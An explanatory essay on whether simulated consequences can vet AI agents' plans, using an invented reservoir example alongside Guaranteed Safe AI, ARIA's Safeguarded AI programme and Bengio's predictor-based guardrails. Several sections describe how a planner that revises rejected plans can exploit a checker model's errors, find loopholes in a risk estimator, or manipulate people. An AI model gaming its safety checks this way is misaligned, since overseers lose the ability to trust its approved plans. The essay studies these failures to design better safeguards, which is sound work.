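# Can simulated consequences be trusted to vet an AI's plans?

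## What it means to check a plan by simulating it

To check a plan by simulating it, a person or a program predicts its consequences in a model of the world before anyone carries it out, then uses the prediction to decide whether the plan may go ahead. Economists have judged climate policies in roughly this way since the late 1970s. The method is now also used to check the plans of AI agents (mostly large language models, or LLMs, that act through software or machines), because their mistakes can cause harm several steps later. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, give this delay as the reason for predicting before acting. An action that looks safe now can change the environment and do damage later, when it is too late for a safeguard that reacts only to the current step.

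In an invented example, a dam stands above a town, and an AI proposes how much water to release on each of the next 30 days. The operator accepts the schedule if the simulated chance of flooding the town is below 1 in 1,000. If the dam releases too little, a storm can fill the reservoir until it overflows. If it releases too much, the released water floods the town directly, or the reservoir is half-empty when summer comes.

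The dam in this example is invented, but a similar system has been developed for Lake Mendocino in northern California. CW3E's *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Using Ensemble Streamflow Predictions for a Multi‐Purpose Reservoir* (2020), a notice from a research centre at the University of California San Diego, describes how it works. Forecasters supply 61 versions of the inflow over the next 15 days. The system simulates the reservoir under each version and sets releases so that the risk of crossing a critical level stays within an agreed tolerance. In a simulation over 26 years of past forecasts, this left a median of 33% more water in the lake at the end of the flood season, with no marked change in flooding downstream. The US Army Corps of Engineers has approved trials of forecast-based releases there since 2019, and the update to the lake's manual described in *Forecast Informed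 Reservoir Operations* would rely on 5-day forecasts. The invented schedule looks six times as far ahead. It also needs a much finer probability estimate than 61 versions can give, since the smallest share above zero is 1 in 61.

### Plans, models and rollouts

A plan can be a fixed sequence of actions, like the release schedule, or a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for each situation, such as opening the gates further if the lake is above a certain mark. Search researchers also call a policy a contingency plan (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020, *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*). A fixed schedule releases the same amount of water even in an unforeseen storm, whereas a policy reacts to what it observes. Simulating a policy therefore requires correctly predicting what it would observe each day, as well as what the water does.

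A world model is anything that predicts what happens next, given a situation and an action. It can be very simple. Taylor, Brodeur and colleagues (2024), in *Variability, Attributes, and Drivers of Optimal Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operating Policies*, simulate 14 Californian reservoirs with one line of bookkeeping,

$S_t = S_{t-1} + Q_t - R_t$

where $S_t$ is the water in storage on day $t$, $Q_t$ the inflow and $R_t$ the release, plus some limits on how much water a dam can safely let go and how fast the release can change. People wrote that equation, so it is a hand-built model. A learned model comes from fitting data, and is typically a neural network that predicts the next state, the next video frame or the next screen.

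*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists three properties that distinguish a world model from other predictors: its predictions depend on the action, it can run for many steps on its own output, and somebody uses the results to make a decision. A rain forecast lacks the first property, because the rain does not depend on the gates. Moerland and colleagues define a model by a different property, reversibility. Inside a model, one can try an action, return to the same state and try another as often as one likes, which is impossible with the real river.

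A rollout is one step-by-step run of a plan inside the model, and the horizon is the number of steps. The release schedule has a horizon of 30 daily steps. The model starts day 13 from the lake level it predicted for day 12, so an error early in the month carries over into the days that follow.

In their textbook chapter *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto distinguish models that list every possible outcome with its probability from models that produce one outcome at random. For the sum of a dozen dice, the first kind gives every possible sum and its probability, while the second gives the sum from one simulated throw. Most complex simulators are of the second kind. A single rollout ends with the town either flooded or dry, so it can't show whether the chance of a flood is below a threshold of 1 in 1,000. To estimate that chance, the operator has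 to draw many different inflow sequences, run the schedule on each and count the floods. If four of 10,000 rollouts end in a flood, the schedule passes with an estimated flood risk of 0.04%, though this is the risk in the model and not necessarily on the real river.

### Three uses of a model

People use world models for more than checking plans. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three uses, and the dam can illustrate all of them.

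The operator could plan with the model by having software try a million schedules in the simulator and pick the one with the best predicted result. The operator could also train a policy on thousands of simulated storms, then let it run the real dam without the simulator. That policy can still have habits it learned from the model's mistakes. Finally, the operator could get a schedule from elsewhere and use the model only to judge it, which Wang and colleagues call model-mediated evaluation.

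A model that does well at one of these jobs may do badly at another. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), a paper on testing robots in simulation, points out that a world model can succeed in established robotics roles, such as generating training data or serving as a practice environment, and still not be a reliable judge of a policy. This seems right, because a policy trained in a rough simulator can still improve in the real world, whereas a model used to judge a plan has to be right about that particular plan. Wang and colleagues add that the value of such a judgment depends on whether the simulated conditions cover the real ones and on how independent the judge is of the system being judged. If the AI that wrote the schedule also predicts its effects, and it models snowmelt poorly, that weakness affects both the schedule and the verdict. Zhao and colleagues' main experiments use this arrangement, with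 the same language model proposing the actions and predicting their consequences.

Judging somebody else's plan can become part of a search if the planner revises and resubmits rejected plans. This is easy to miss because the judge is not searching for anything, which makes this look like the safest of the three uses. Suppose an AI's schedule is rejected because its simulated flood risk is 1 in 300. The AI shifts some water from day 9 to day 6 and resubmits, and the simulated risk falls to 1 in 700. After another adjustment it falls to 1 in 1,200, and the schedule passes. Nobody wrote an optimizer (a procedure that searches for the plan with the best predicted score), but the loop behaves like one because it produces variants, scores them in the model and stops when one passes. Sutton and Barto's chapter uses the term "plan-space planning" for this kind of search, in which each step turns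 one whole plan into another.

Builders of AI agents set up such loops on purpose. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests one for software agents. A planner proposes a series of tool calls, a verifier checks for missing tools, malformed arguments and unmet preconditions, and the planner revises the plan to fix any problems found. This verifier does not simulate consequences, but the loop has the same structure. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), another survey, describes a system that does simulate consequences, by running candidate plans in a world model and revising them before execution.

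Feedback makes the search much faster. In *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, Lu (2026) had a simple repair program look for the one correct candidate among 2,187. Trying them blindly took 1,094 calls to the checker on average. The average fell to about 10 when the checker also returned an input on which the candidate had failed, and the program skipped every candidate that would fail on it too. Lu's checker was exact, so the speedup had no downside. When the checker is a model that is wrong in places, the same feedback can also help the search find, sooner, a plan that passes because the model is wrong about it. Researchers call this model exploitation.

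Even without feedback, repetition alone does damage. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, works out how often a good candidate emerges from $N$ independent tries against a fallible checker. Let $p$ be the share of proposals that are really good, $\tau$ the share of good ones that the checker accepts, and $f$ the share of bad ones that it accepts. One try then yields an accepted good candidate with probability $a = \tau p$, and an accepted candidate of either kind with probability $s = a + f(1-p)$. The chance of ending up with a good one is

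$\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$

which climbs with $N$ and stalls at $a/s$, the share of acceptances that are deserved. The chance of ending up with a bad one climbs in the same way, towards $1 - a/s$. Put in some made-up numbers for the dam. One proposed schedule in ten is really safe, and the check passes every safe schedule and 5% of the unsafe ones. With a single submission, the chance that the operator approves an unsafe schedule is 4.5%. With up to 20 submissions, stopping at the first pass, it is about 30%, and the check itself is exactly as good as before.

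*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found a related pattern in AI-written code that had to pass automatic tests. Each attempt started afresh, but the rate of false passes still rose with the number of attempts, because the easy tasks dropped out after a few tries and false passes were more common on the hard ones that remained. An AI that reads its rejections is not drawing at random, so the actual figure could be lower than the 30% if its revisions make the schedule safer, or higher if they only make it look safer in the model.

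### Two sources of experience

Climate economists have a longer record of checking plans this way. They use integrated assessment models (IAMs), which are hand-built models that link the economy and the climate in order to compare policies. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) describes the latest version of DICE, the most widely used IAM. In DICE, a simulated world economy turns capital and labour into output and emits greenhouse gases. Equations convert the emissions into concentrations in the air, and then into degrees of warming. A damage function turns the warming into lost output, and people consume or invest what is left. The model then adds up the well-being each generation gets from consumption, discounting later generations, to give a single number for welfare. A plan in DICE is a path of emission cuts in five-year steps, which reduce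 output now and prevent damage later. The modeller can let the computer search for the path with the highest welfare, which Barrage and Nordhaus call policy optimization, or enter a given path and see the result, which they call policy evaluation. How far to trust the results has long been disputed. *Climate Change through the Lens of Macroeconomic Modeling* (Fernández-Villaverde, Gillingham and Scheidegger, 2024) cites the economist Robert Pindyck's 2013 charge that IAMs are nearly useless for policy analysis, but argues that better data, climate science and computing have since made the charge much weaker.

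The other source is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy by trial, error and reward. In the model-based kind, the program also practises in a world model, usually a learned one, which can speed up learning. In a small maze from Sutton and Barto's chapter, an agent that learned only from real steps took about 25 attempts to reach near-optimal performance, while an agent that added 50 simulated steps to every real one took three. The drawback is what Zidan and colleagues call model bias: long simulated runs drift away from reality, and the policy can learn to exploit the drift. Researchers in this field can quickly run the policy for real and see how wrong the model was, whereas climate economists cannot replay the twenty-first century to test a different carbon price.

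### What has to hold for a pass to mean anything

Passing a simulated check counts in a plan's favor if four conditions hold: the prediction is accurate for this plan, the score measures what matters, the search that produced the plan has not selected for the model's errors, and the decision follows the prediction.

A model that is accurate on average can still give the wrong verdict on a plan. Wang and colleagues call an error decision-critical if it changes a safety-relevant part of the decision, such as which plans are feasible or which one ranks as safest. The reservoir model could misjudge ordinary flows every day of the month without changing the verdict, but a slight error about one storm could reverse it. Some errors are also harder to discover than others. In another of Sutton and Barto's mazes, the usual path closes while the agent's model still shows it open, so the agent walks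 into the barrier and eventually finds the new way round. In a further maze, a shortcut opens, but the standard agents never find it because it isn't in their models and they have no reason to look. Similarly, the operator will discover that the reservoir model is too optimistic if an approved schedule floods the town, but an overly pessimistic model can go uncorrected for years because nobody runs the good schedules it rejects.

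Even with a perfect prediction, the check misses any harm that the score leaves out. The rule for the dam counts only floods in the town, so a schedule that slowly empties the reservoir over the month would pass, even though it would leave the town without water in August.

The condition about search is needed because nobody can observe in advance how accurate the model is for a given schedule. If it is accurate for this one, the number of schedules tried before does not matter. But the operator has only a record of how well the model predicted other schedules, and that record is a reliable guide only if the new schedule is like the old ones in whatever causes the model's errors. After forty revisions against the same model, it may not be. Taylor and colleagues found a similar problem with real reservoirs when they had an algorithm tune release policies on about ten years of forecasts. Unless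 the training years contained large floods, the tuning overfitted, producing policies that suited those years but could not be relied on in others.

The remaining step is to link the prediction to the decision. Zhao and colleagues compare two ways of doing this. In one, the agent receives the prediction as advice and may ignore it. In the other, a gate uses the prediction to either let the action through or send it back for revision, then checks the revised action too. They also found that the gains in safety could persist even when they deliberately corrupted the content of the predictions. If an agent becomes cautious after any warning, regardless of what it contains, it may well do less harm, but the simulation has not vetted its plans.

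## Setting the rule a plan must pass

Before simulating anything, someone has to decide which results would let the plan go ahead. In the dam example, the rule was that the simulated flood risk had to be below 1 in 1,000 over 30 days. Several groups of AI researchers want approval to depend on rules of this kind. The most detailed version is Guaranteed Safe AI, a family of approaches that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that testing alone cannot give enough confidence in a dangerous system. For example, if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But that holds only while driving conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they get used to them.

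### The parts of Guaranteed Safe AI

In this scheme, an AI's output takes effect only after a check that uses a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification defines exactly which outcomes are acceptable and with what probability. The verifier works out whether the output meets the specification in the world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues treat the specification as a function $\psi(\pi, m)$, which gives a number between 0 and 1 for each policy $\pi$ and world model $m$. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system passes if it falls in a permitted range. For the dam, $\psi(\pi, m)$ could be the probability that the town stays dry for 30 days when the gates follow schedule $\pi$ in model $m$, with a permitted range of 0.999 to 1.

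The world model may return a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. This helps when nobody can assign odds to something, such as whether the gate operator opens the gates on time. The model allows any delay up to, say, two hours, and the verifier has to check the schedule against every delay in that range.

Each component can be more or less rigorous, and the paper grades the options by how much safety they would give if they worked:

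| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A pool of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Natural language, which a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
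| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomized tests built from a template |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify physics | Logic that relies on neural networks for some concepts | Automated search for failures from outside the system |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that an AI wrote and people audited | The same search, using the system's internal states |
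| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Such sampling, aimed first at likely failures |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known error after a finite time |
| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof that people can read |

The levels in different columns do not correspond to each other. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above.

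The dam check would do fairly well here. The reservoir model is at level 3 if hydrologists have audited it. The flood rule, which people wrote by hand for one limited property, is also at level 3. Random rollouts are roughly a level 6 verifier, because the estimated risk approaches the model's true risk as the number of rollouts grows. Reporting the estimate's possible error moves the check towards level 8 and can change the verdict. Four floods in 10,000 rollouts gave an estimate of 0.04%. The upper 95% confidence limit is about 0.09%, so the schedule still passes. At 99% confidence the limit is about 0.12%, and the schedule fails. The rule therefore needs to state a confidence level as well as a threshold.

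### What a proof about a model establishes

A verifier at level 9 or 10 can supply a proof, but that isn't enough, because the proof depends on the model's assumptions. As a made-up example, suppose the reservoir can hold 100 million cubic metres of water and now contains 60 million. The schedule releases 3 million a day, and in the model no more than 4 million flow in on any day. The lake then gains at most 1 million a day and holds at most 90 million after 30 days, so in the model it cannot overflow.

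That is a complete proof. It covers every pattern of inflow that the model allows, which no number of rollouts could do. If a storm brings 45 million cubic metres on the first day, the lake would have to hold 102 million, so it would overflow. The proof would still be correct, because it established only that the lake cannot overflow if the daily inflow never exceeds 4 million. It gave no evidence that the inflow will stay within that limit.

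The modeller can make the assumption safer by raising the limit. A model is a sound overapproximation if it allows everything that can really happen. Such a model doesn't have to be exact, so nobody has to predict the inflow on day 17. But with a limit of 5 million a day, the lake could reach 120 million in the model, and the same schedule fails. If the model allows every physically possible storm, perhaps no schedule passes. Much of the dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI is about whether a model of anything complicated can be sound and still allow useful plans to pass.

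Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a way to discount a proof for doubts about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, then a policy that provably meets its specification for $n$ steps will meet it in reality with probability at least

$(1-\epsilon)^n$

With an error probability of 1 in 1,000 per day, the 30-day schedule gets 97%, which leaves up to a 3% chance of failure, about thirty times what the rule allows. To get that below 1 in 1,000, the model's error probability would have to be about 1 in 30,000 per day, and even then there would be no room for floods that the model does predict. The discount is pessimistic, because the town does not always flood when the model is wrong. Still, showing an error rate that low with 95% confidence would take nearly 250 years of daily predictions without an error. For most plans, the doubt about the model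 will be far larger than any doubt the verifier can remove.

### ARIA's gatekeeper and what became of it

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is a £59m programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's original thesis, sets out a plan to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would work out the consequences of another AI's actions and keep that AI within agreed limits. General-purpose AI models would help experts write the world model and the specification, and would search for the proofs. A program simple enough for people to trust would then check each proof. If verification failed, a more cautious backup policy would take over.

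A typical claim to prove would have the form "if A is true at time $t_0$, the probability of B at time $t_1$ lies within this range". Dalrymple also gives an example of a specification that measures harm relative to doing nothing:

$P(\text{harm if the AI acts, and no harm if it does nothing}) \le p$

Both halves refer to the same circumstances, so for the dam the model would have to run each storm twice, once with the schedule and once with the gates left alone. Suppose the town floods in 4 of 10,000 simulated storms with the schedule and in 30 without it, including 3 of those 4. The AI is then responsible for only one flood, a risk of 0.01%. Nobody can observe this number in reality, because each real storm happens only once.

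The programme also had a political aim. Dalrymple hoped that a demonstration in one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid, would convince scientists that quantitative guarantees were feasible. Countries and companies might then agree to use the most powerful AI only inside systems with such guarantees. In a simple game-theoretic model, agreeing was rational if the work took less than 15 years and delivered more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way.

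That plan has changed considerably. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains why the agency cancelled funding for a dedicated machine-learning team shortly before applications closed. General AI models were improving faster than Dalrymple had expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. In the new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Nora Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, moves the £18m set aside for that work to software tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also judges timely international consensus on a gatekeeper to be less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. ARIA's current programme page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, adds that the agency dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems and is putting £22m into eight cybersecurity projects.

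Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because a program's code largely determines what it does, so a model can be very close to the real thing. Ammann also points to a precedent, an earlier American programme in which formally verified software, including an operating-system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. But success with software would be little evidence that the approach works for dams, where the weather is the difficult part. The new thesis still lists water operations and electricity grids among possible applications, but the current programme is due to end in 2027 and no longer includes its largest effort on physical systems.

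### Predictors that take the pessimist seriously

Another proposal relies less on proof and more on the predictor's honesty. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict events without pursuing goals. Its world model generates theories to explain the data, and a second component answers questions by weighing those theories. Used as a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action causes harm, and block the action if the probability is too high. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch, and the installation goes ahead only if its predicted effects stay within thresholds that people set beforehand. Some guardrails already use ordinary language models to make such predictions, but they lack the theory behind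 this proposal.

Part of that theory is a limit on harm that holds even though nobody knows which theory of the world is right. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the problem to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory. A majority vote may overrule that person. If the committee always goes by its most pessimistic member, it will never underestimate the danger, but it will also reject almost everything. The compromise is to listen to the most pessimistic member whose theory is still plausible given the data:

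$P(H=1 \mid x, \tau^*, D) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \in M_\alpha} P(H=1 \mid x, \tau, D)$

Here $H=1$ means that harm occurs, $x$ is the proposed action and its context, $D$ is the data so far and $\tau^*$ is the true theory. $M_\alpha$ is the set of plausible theories. When theories are ranked by their probability given the data, $M_\alpha$ contains each theory whose probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. The inequality holds at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$ if $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, where $P(\tau^*)$ is the true theory's probability before any data came in.

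For the dam, suppose that three theories fit the river's records. In the first, which has a probability of 90%, storms are as they were last century and the schedule's flood risk is 0.02%. In the second, which has a probability of 8%, storms have become heavier and the risk is 0.2%. In the third, which has a probability of 2%, warm rain now melts the snow above the lake and the risk is 2%. The weighted average is 0.074%, so the schedule passes if the operator simply averages the risks.

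Under the cautious rule, the result depends on $\alpha$. At 0.1, only the first theory counts and the schedule passes. At 0.05, the theory with heavier storms also counts, and the schedule fails with a flood risk of 0.2%. At 0.01, the snow theory counts too, and the flood risk rises to 2%. If the three theories started out equally probable and $\delta$ is 5%, the guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be below about 0.017. The snow theory then counts, and the schedule fails because the flood risk is twenty times the limit.

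The key assumption is that the true theory is on the list and started with a probability above zero. If the river follows a fourth theory, the inequality may not hold. A simpler version uses only the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm. It requires independent observations from an unchanging source, and holds only after "enough" data, with no stated amount.

Bengio and colleagues tested the cautious rule in a game with ten possible actions, in which a reward above a certain level made the machine explode. With $\alpha$ close to 0, the rule blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it blocked few actions, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as plain averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse. This result is modest, given that the world was tiny and the true theory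 was on the list. The paper leaves several problems open, including how to calculate the probabilities for realistic theories and how to stop the agent from learning to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

A predictor could also understate risks because it has come to prefer some outcome. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) want to prevent this by never rewarding the predictor during training for the effects of its predictions. They prove that the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most $C \times R$, where $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that do equally well on the training objective, and $C$ is the factor by which training could raise that share. They argue that both numbers are small but have not measured them, and the design is still partly a list of requirements. The result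 also doesn't cover honest mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power. The guarantee is relative to what one could infer from the data, much as the proof about the lake was relative to a limit on the inflow.

Their guardrail also compares acting with abstaining, but unlike ARIA's example, it uses the increase in the log-odds of harm, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. For small probabilities, this increase depends almost entirely on the ratio of the two probabilities, so going from 1 in a million to 2 in a million counts about as much as going from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. ARIA's version would treat the second increase as up to a thousand times worse.

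Yann LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* puts the rule inside the planner. The AI looks for the actions whose predicted consequences carry the lowest total penalty, and its designers can fix some of the penalties as guardrails. In 2025, Meta moved objects with robot arms by planning in a learned model, V-JEPA 2, but the only penalty was for distance from a picture of the goal. Because this design has no separate check, it is especially vulnerable to model exploitation.

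### Objections and replies

Many critics of Guaranteed Safe AI favor formal verification and use it themselves, but doubt that it can work in the open world, where a model that is both sound and useful may be too large to build or check. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every other safety method also relies on beliefs about the world, only less openly. Both points seem right, but they show that the guarantee's assumptions and uncertainty can be stated openly, not that the guarantee is strong. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI can become able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because such a model might exist only inside the AI's own network, where nobody can audit it, and an AI with a poor model can still do great harm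 by accident.

Human psychology is probably the hardest case. Dalrymple and colleagues would handle people as in the example of the late gate operator, by allowing for a set of behaviours without assigning odds to them. Critics ask what that set would contain for an AI that might manipulate the people it talks to. If it includes every way someone can be talked into something, hardly any message will pass, but leaving some out means the guarantee no longer covers manipulation. Defenders accept that the approach is a poor fit for open conversation and recommend it for fields where the science is settled and the dynamics aren't chaotic, such as electricity grids and supply chains. Dalrymple set similar conditions for ARIA's early demonstrations.

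That concession leads to another complaint, which is that advocates cite very capable general AI to explain why guarantees are necessary, but turn to closed domains to explain why they are possible. The advocates answer that the benefits of many narrow applications can add up, and that secure software and infrastructure would limit the damage a rogue AI could do. This is a good reason to fund the work, but it doesn't show how to vet the plans of an agent that deals with people all day.

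The specification may be a weaker point than the model. Advocates have proposed very different specifications for machines that make DNA. One would model how each protein of a virus interacts with the proteins on the surface of human cells, and forbid any sequence that could help a virus enter cells, which would also rule out some useful gene therapies. Another would have a biosafety board approve a list of sequences, and require proof only that the machine cannot make anything else. The second proof is far easier because it involves no biology, but the safety of the sequences then depends entirely on the board's judgment.

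Ammann agrees that once AI does most of the proving, trust will rest on the specifications and assumptions, and wants tools that help people audit them. Defenders add that a specification only has to name the states to avoid, and need not capture everything people value. It can also cover a short period. Each day, the verifier could prove that the release leaves the lake low enough for the old manual rule to prevent a flood, rather than proving that the dam is safe for 30 days. If the proof fails, the manual rule takes over. This helps with the dam because a forecast for tomorrow is much better than one for day 30. But it requires a backup that works, and many plans have none, such as sending an email, which can't be undone.

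Defenders also recommend monitoring the system while it runs, and they are right to, despite one critic's objection that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. The guarantee depends on the model, and monitoring can show when the model is no longer accurate. Critics have a stronger case when they ask for a working demonstration. Defenders said in early 2025 that it was too soon to expect one, which was fair at the time. ARIA has since turned towards software, and the request is still unmet for anything like the dam.

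### A specification for the dam

The rule for the dam can now be more exact than "below 1 in 1,000". Suppose that the lake holds between 55 and 65 million cubic metres at the start. For every inflow model $m$ in an agreed set, and with 99% confidence, the schedule must satisfy

$P_m(\text{the river in town exceeds level } L \text{ on any of the 30 days}) \le 0.001$

$P_m(\text{flood under the schedule, none under the manual rule}) \le 0.0002$

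$P_m(40 \le S_{30} \le 70) \ge 0.95$

where $S_{30}$ is the water in the lake on the last day, in millions of cubic metres. The last line rules out the schedule that passes by emptying the lake, and also one that holds all the water back until day 30 and leaves next month's operator with a full reservoir.

A verifier could apply this test, but it leaves a lot unsettled. It counts a river one centimetre above $L$ the same as a metre of water in every house, and it leaves out fish, farms and the next town downstream. The test also uses the manual rule as its baseline, and a different baseline could reverse the verdict. If "doing nothing" meant keeping the gates shut, many storms would flood the town anyway, so very few of the floods under the AI's schedule would count against it.

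The period a risk limit covers also matters. A risk of 1 in 1,000 per month, approved every month for ten years, adds up to about 11%. If someone misread the limit as daily, the risk would be about 3% in a single month. In Bengio and colleagues' game, even a guardrail that used the true theory let the machine explode often when it allowed a 10% risk per action, since 25 such actions make an explosion 93% likely.

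The choice of 1 in 1,000 is not a technical matter either. Dalrymple and colleagues say that society should ideally set such limits by collective deliberation. Here, the town's residents bear the flood risk, while farmers elsewhere may care more about having water in August.

Finally, the rule doesn't cover months when no schedule passes. After a wet autumn, the lake may be so full that every schedule has a flood risk above 1 in 1,000. The check then blocks them all in favor of the manual rule, which stays in force even if its risk is 1 in 50 and the AI has found a schedule with a risk of 1 in 500.

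## Choosing a world model and testing it against reality

The dam's specification requires a schedule to pass in every inflow model in an agreed set. Someone still has to choose those models and find out how far to trust them. In a webinar on simulation, the FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, describes the options as a spectrum from learned models, for systems with plenty of data, to hand-built ones.

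### How hand-built and learned models go wrong

A hand-built model usually fails because it leaves something out. The reservoir equation has no term for evaporation, leaks or a landslide into the lake. Running the simulation won't reveal when one of these matters, but an engineer who reads the equation can see what is missing and estimate its size. For example, a lake of 4 square kilometres that loses 5 mm a day to evaporation would lose 0.6 million cubic metres in 30 days, which is too little to change the verdict.

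A learned model can pick up effects that nobody thought to write down, as long as they appear in the data. It is weak in situations the data do not cover. Suppose the wettest day in the dam's 40 years of records brought 150 mm of rain. For a day with 300 mm, a neural network still gives an inflow to as many decimal places as for any other day, although nothing in the data determined it. As Wang and colleagues note, a physics simulator may include explicit assumptions about where it is valid, whereas a learned simulator relies on assumptions about its data and how well it generalizes.

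For the dam, a hand-built model is the better starting point, because water is conserved in a storm of any size. The share of rain that reaches the lake is harder to derive from first principles, so modellers usually fit that part to data. Most practical models combine hand-built and fitted parts in this way, and the fitted parts warrant as much suspicion as a neural network.

### What a learned model can lose

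Learned models also differ in what they represent, and a check cannot find a danger that its model leaves out. The table adapts Wang and colleagues' classification and adds language models.

| Kind of model | What it predicts | What it can lose | At the dam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact state (Dreamer) | A short internal code for the situation | Hazards that the code drops or confuses with harmless situations | A slowly rising reading from a leak sensor |
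| Value-only (MuZero) | Rewards and whatever else the planner needs | Anything the reward leaves out | The river level in town, if the reward counts only stored water |
| Video (Genie) | Images of what happens next | The physics behind a realistic picture | How much water really passes through the gate |
| Spatial (OccWorld) | Which parts of space are occupied | Rare or hidden objects, and futures that could go several ways | A tree trunk drifting towards the gates under water |
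| Language model | A description of the next situation | Facts that the text never mentions | A broken gate that is missing from the log |

Good predictions don't guarantee that a model has kept the information needed to check a plan. If the leak sensor's readings never affected the lake level in 40 years, a compact-state model can discard them and still fit the data perfectly. A value-only model has the further drawback that it can't be used later to check effects on fish or the next town downstream, because nobody trained it to predict them.

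When the simulator is a language model, supplying missing facts helps. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a text game about household chores. The contents of a closed drawer matter in the game, but the player's description leaves them out, so the researchers gave their simulator the full initial state of the house.

### When one model plans and predicts

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains that a language model can learn to propose plans and to predict their effects from the same training. A record of actions and their results is a sequence of text, so a model that learns to continue such sequences learns which actions tend to come next and what tends to follow them.

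This shared origin can make the check much weaker. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an AI overlooks snowmelt in 5% of its schedules and a separately built river model overlooks it in 5% of its predictions. If these lapses are unrelated, they occur together in 1 case in 400. If a single model writes the schedules and predicts the river, they could occur together in as many as 1 case in 20, and at that rate the check would give no protection against this error.

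Two different models are not necessarily independent. Wang and colleagues warn of common-mode failure, in which shared data or shared internal representations cause several components to fail together. If the only river gauge washes away in every large flood, every model fitted to its readings will underestimate large floods. Checking which data the planner and the predictor share is therefore more useful than checking whether they have different names. Independence can also make vetting worse when the planner's own predictions are the best available, since a separate but poor model will block good plans and miss bad ones. An AI can also write a hand-built model as readable code, which gives people a chance to spot the shared error but does not remove it.

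### When people react to the plan

A model fitted to past behaviour can fail because people change their behaviour in response to the plan. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that statistical models of the economy could not predict the effects of new policies. The standard example is inflation and unemployment. For years, unemployment had tended to be lower when inflation was higher, so models fitted to those years implied that a government could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. That worked only until people came to expect the inflation and built it into wages and prices. In the 1970s, several countries had high inflation and high unemployment at the same time.

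The same thing could happen at the dam. Suppose farmers around the lake have always pumped about 0.5 million cubic metres a day, and a model fitted to the records predicts the same for next month. The AI's schedule lowers the lake towards the end of the month to make room for storms, and the operator publishes it. Farmers see that the water will be low and fill their ponds early, taking 1 million cubic metres a day for the first 20 days. The model predicted that the lake would hold 48 million cubic metres on day 30, but it holds only 38 million, below the 40 million that the specification requires.

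Testing the model on withheld records would not have revealed this, because farmers never saw such a schedule in those months either. Lucas's remedy was to model people's aims and constraints, which stay the same when the policy changes. This replaces a well-measured regularity with assumptions about motives, so it is not always an improvement. Here, knowing the limit on how much water farmers can store may be enough. If their ponds hold 12 million cubic metres in total, the operator can require a schedule to pass even if farmers fill them all. Markets rarely have such a limit, and Zidan and colleagues list reflexivity, the effect of beliefs and predictions on the thing predicted, among the fundamental bottlenecks for world models in business and finance.

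### Predicting hidden data

The usual first test is to hide some of the data, build the model on the rest and compare its predictions with what was hidden. The benchmark in *GigaWorld-1* does this with 2,989 recordings of real robots doing eight tasks. It hides whole episodes, so no test episode shares footage with the training data. The world model gets only the first frame of a hidden episode. The policy chooses an action, the model generates the next images, and the policy uses those to choose its next action, until the task ends.

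Testing the full length matters because small errors accumulate. Several video models produced convincing short clips, but over 40 seconds the viewpoint drifted and objects turned into other objects. At the dam, an error of 0.1 million cubic metres a day adds up to 3 million over 30 days if it is always in the same direction, but typically to only about 0.5 million if its direction varies at random. A test of one-day predictions would not distinguish these cases.

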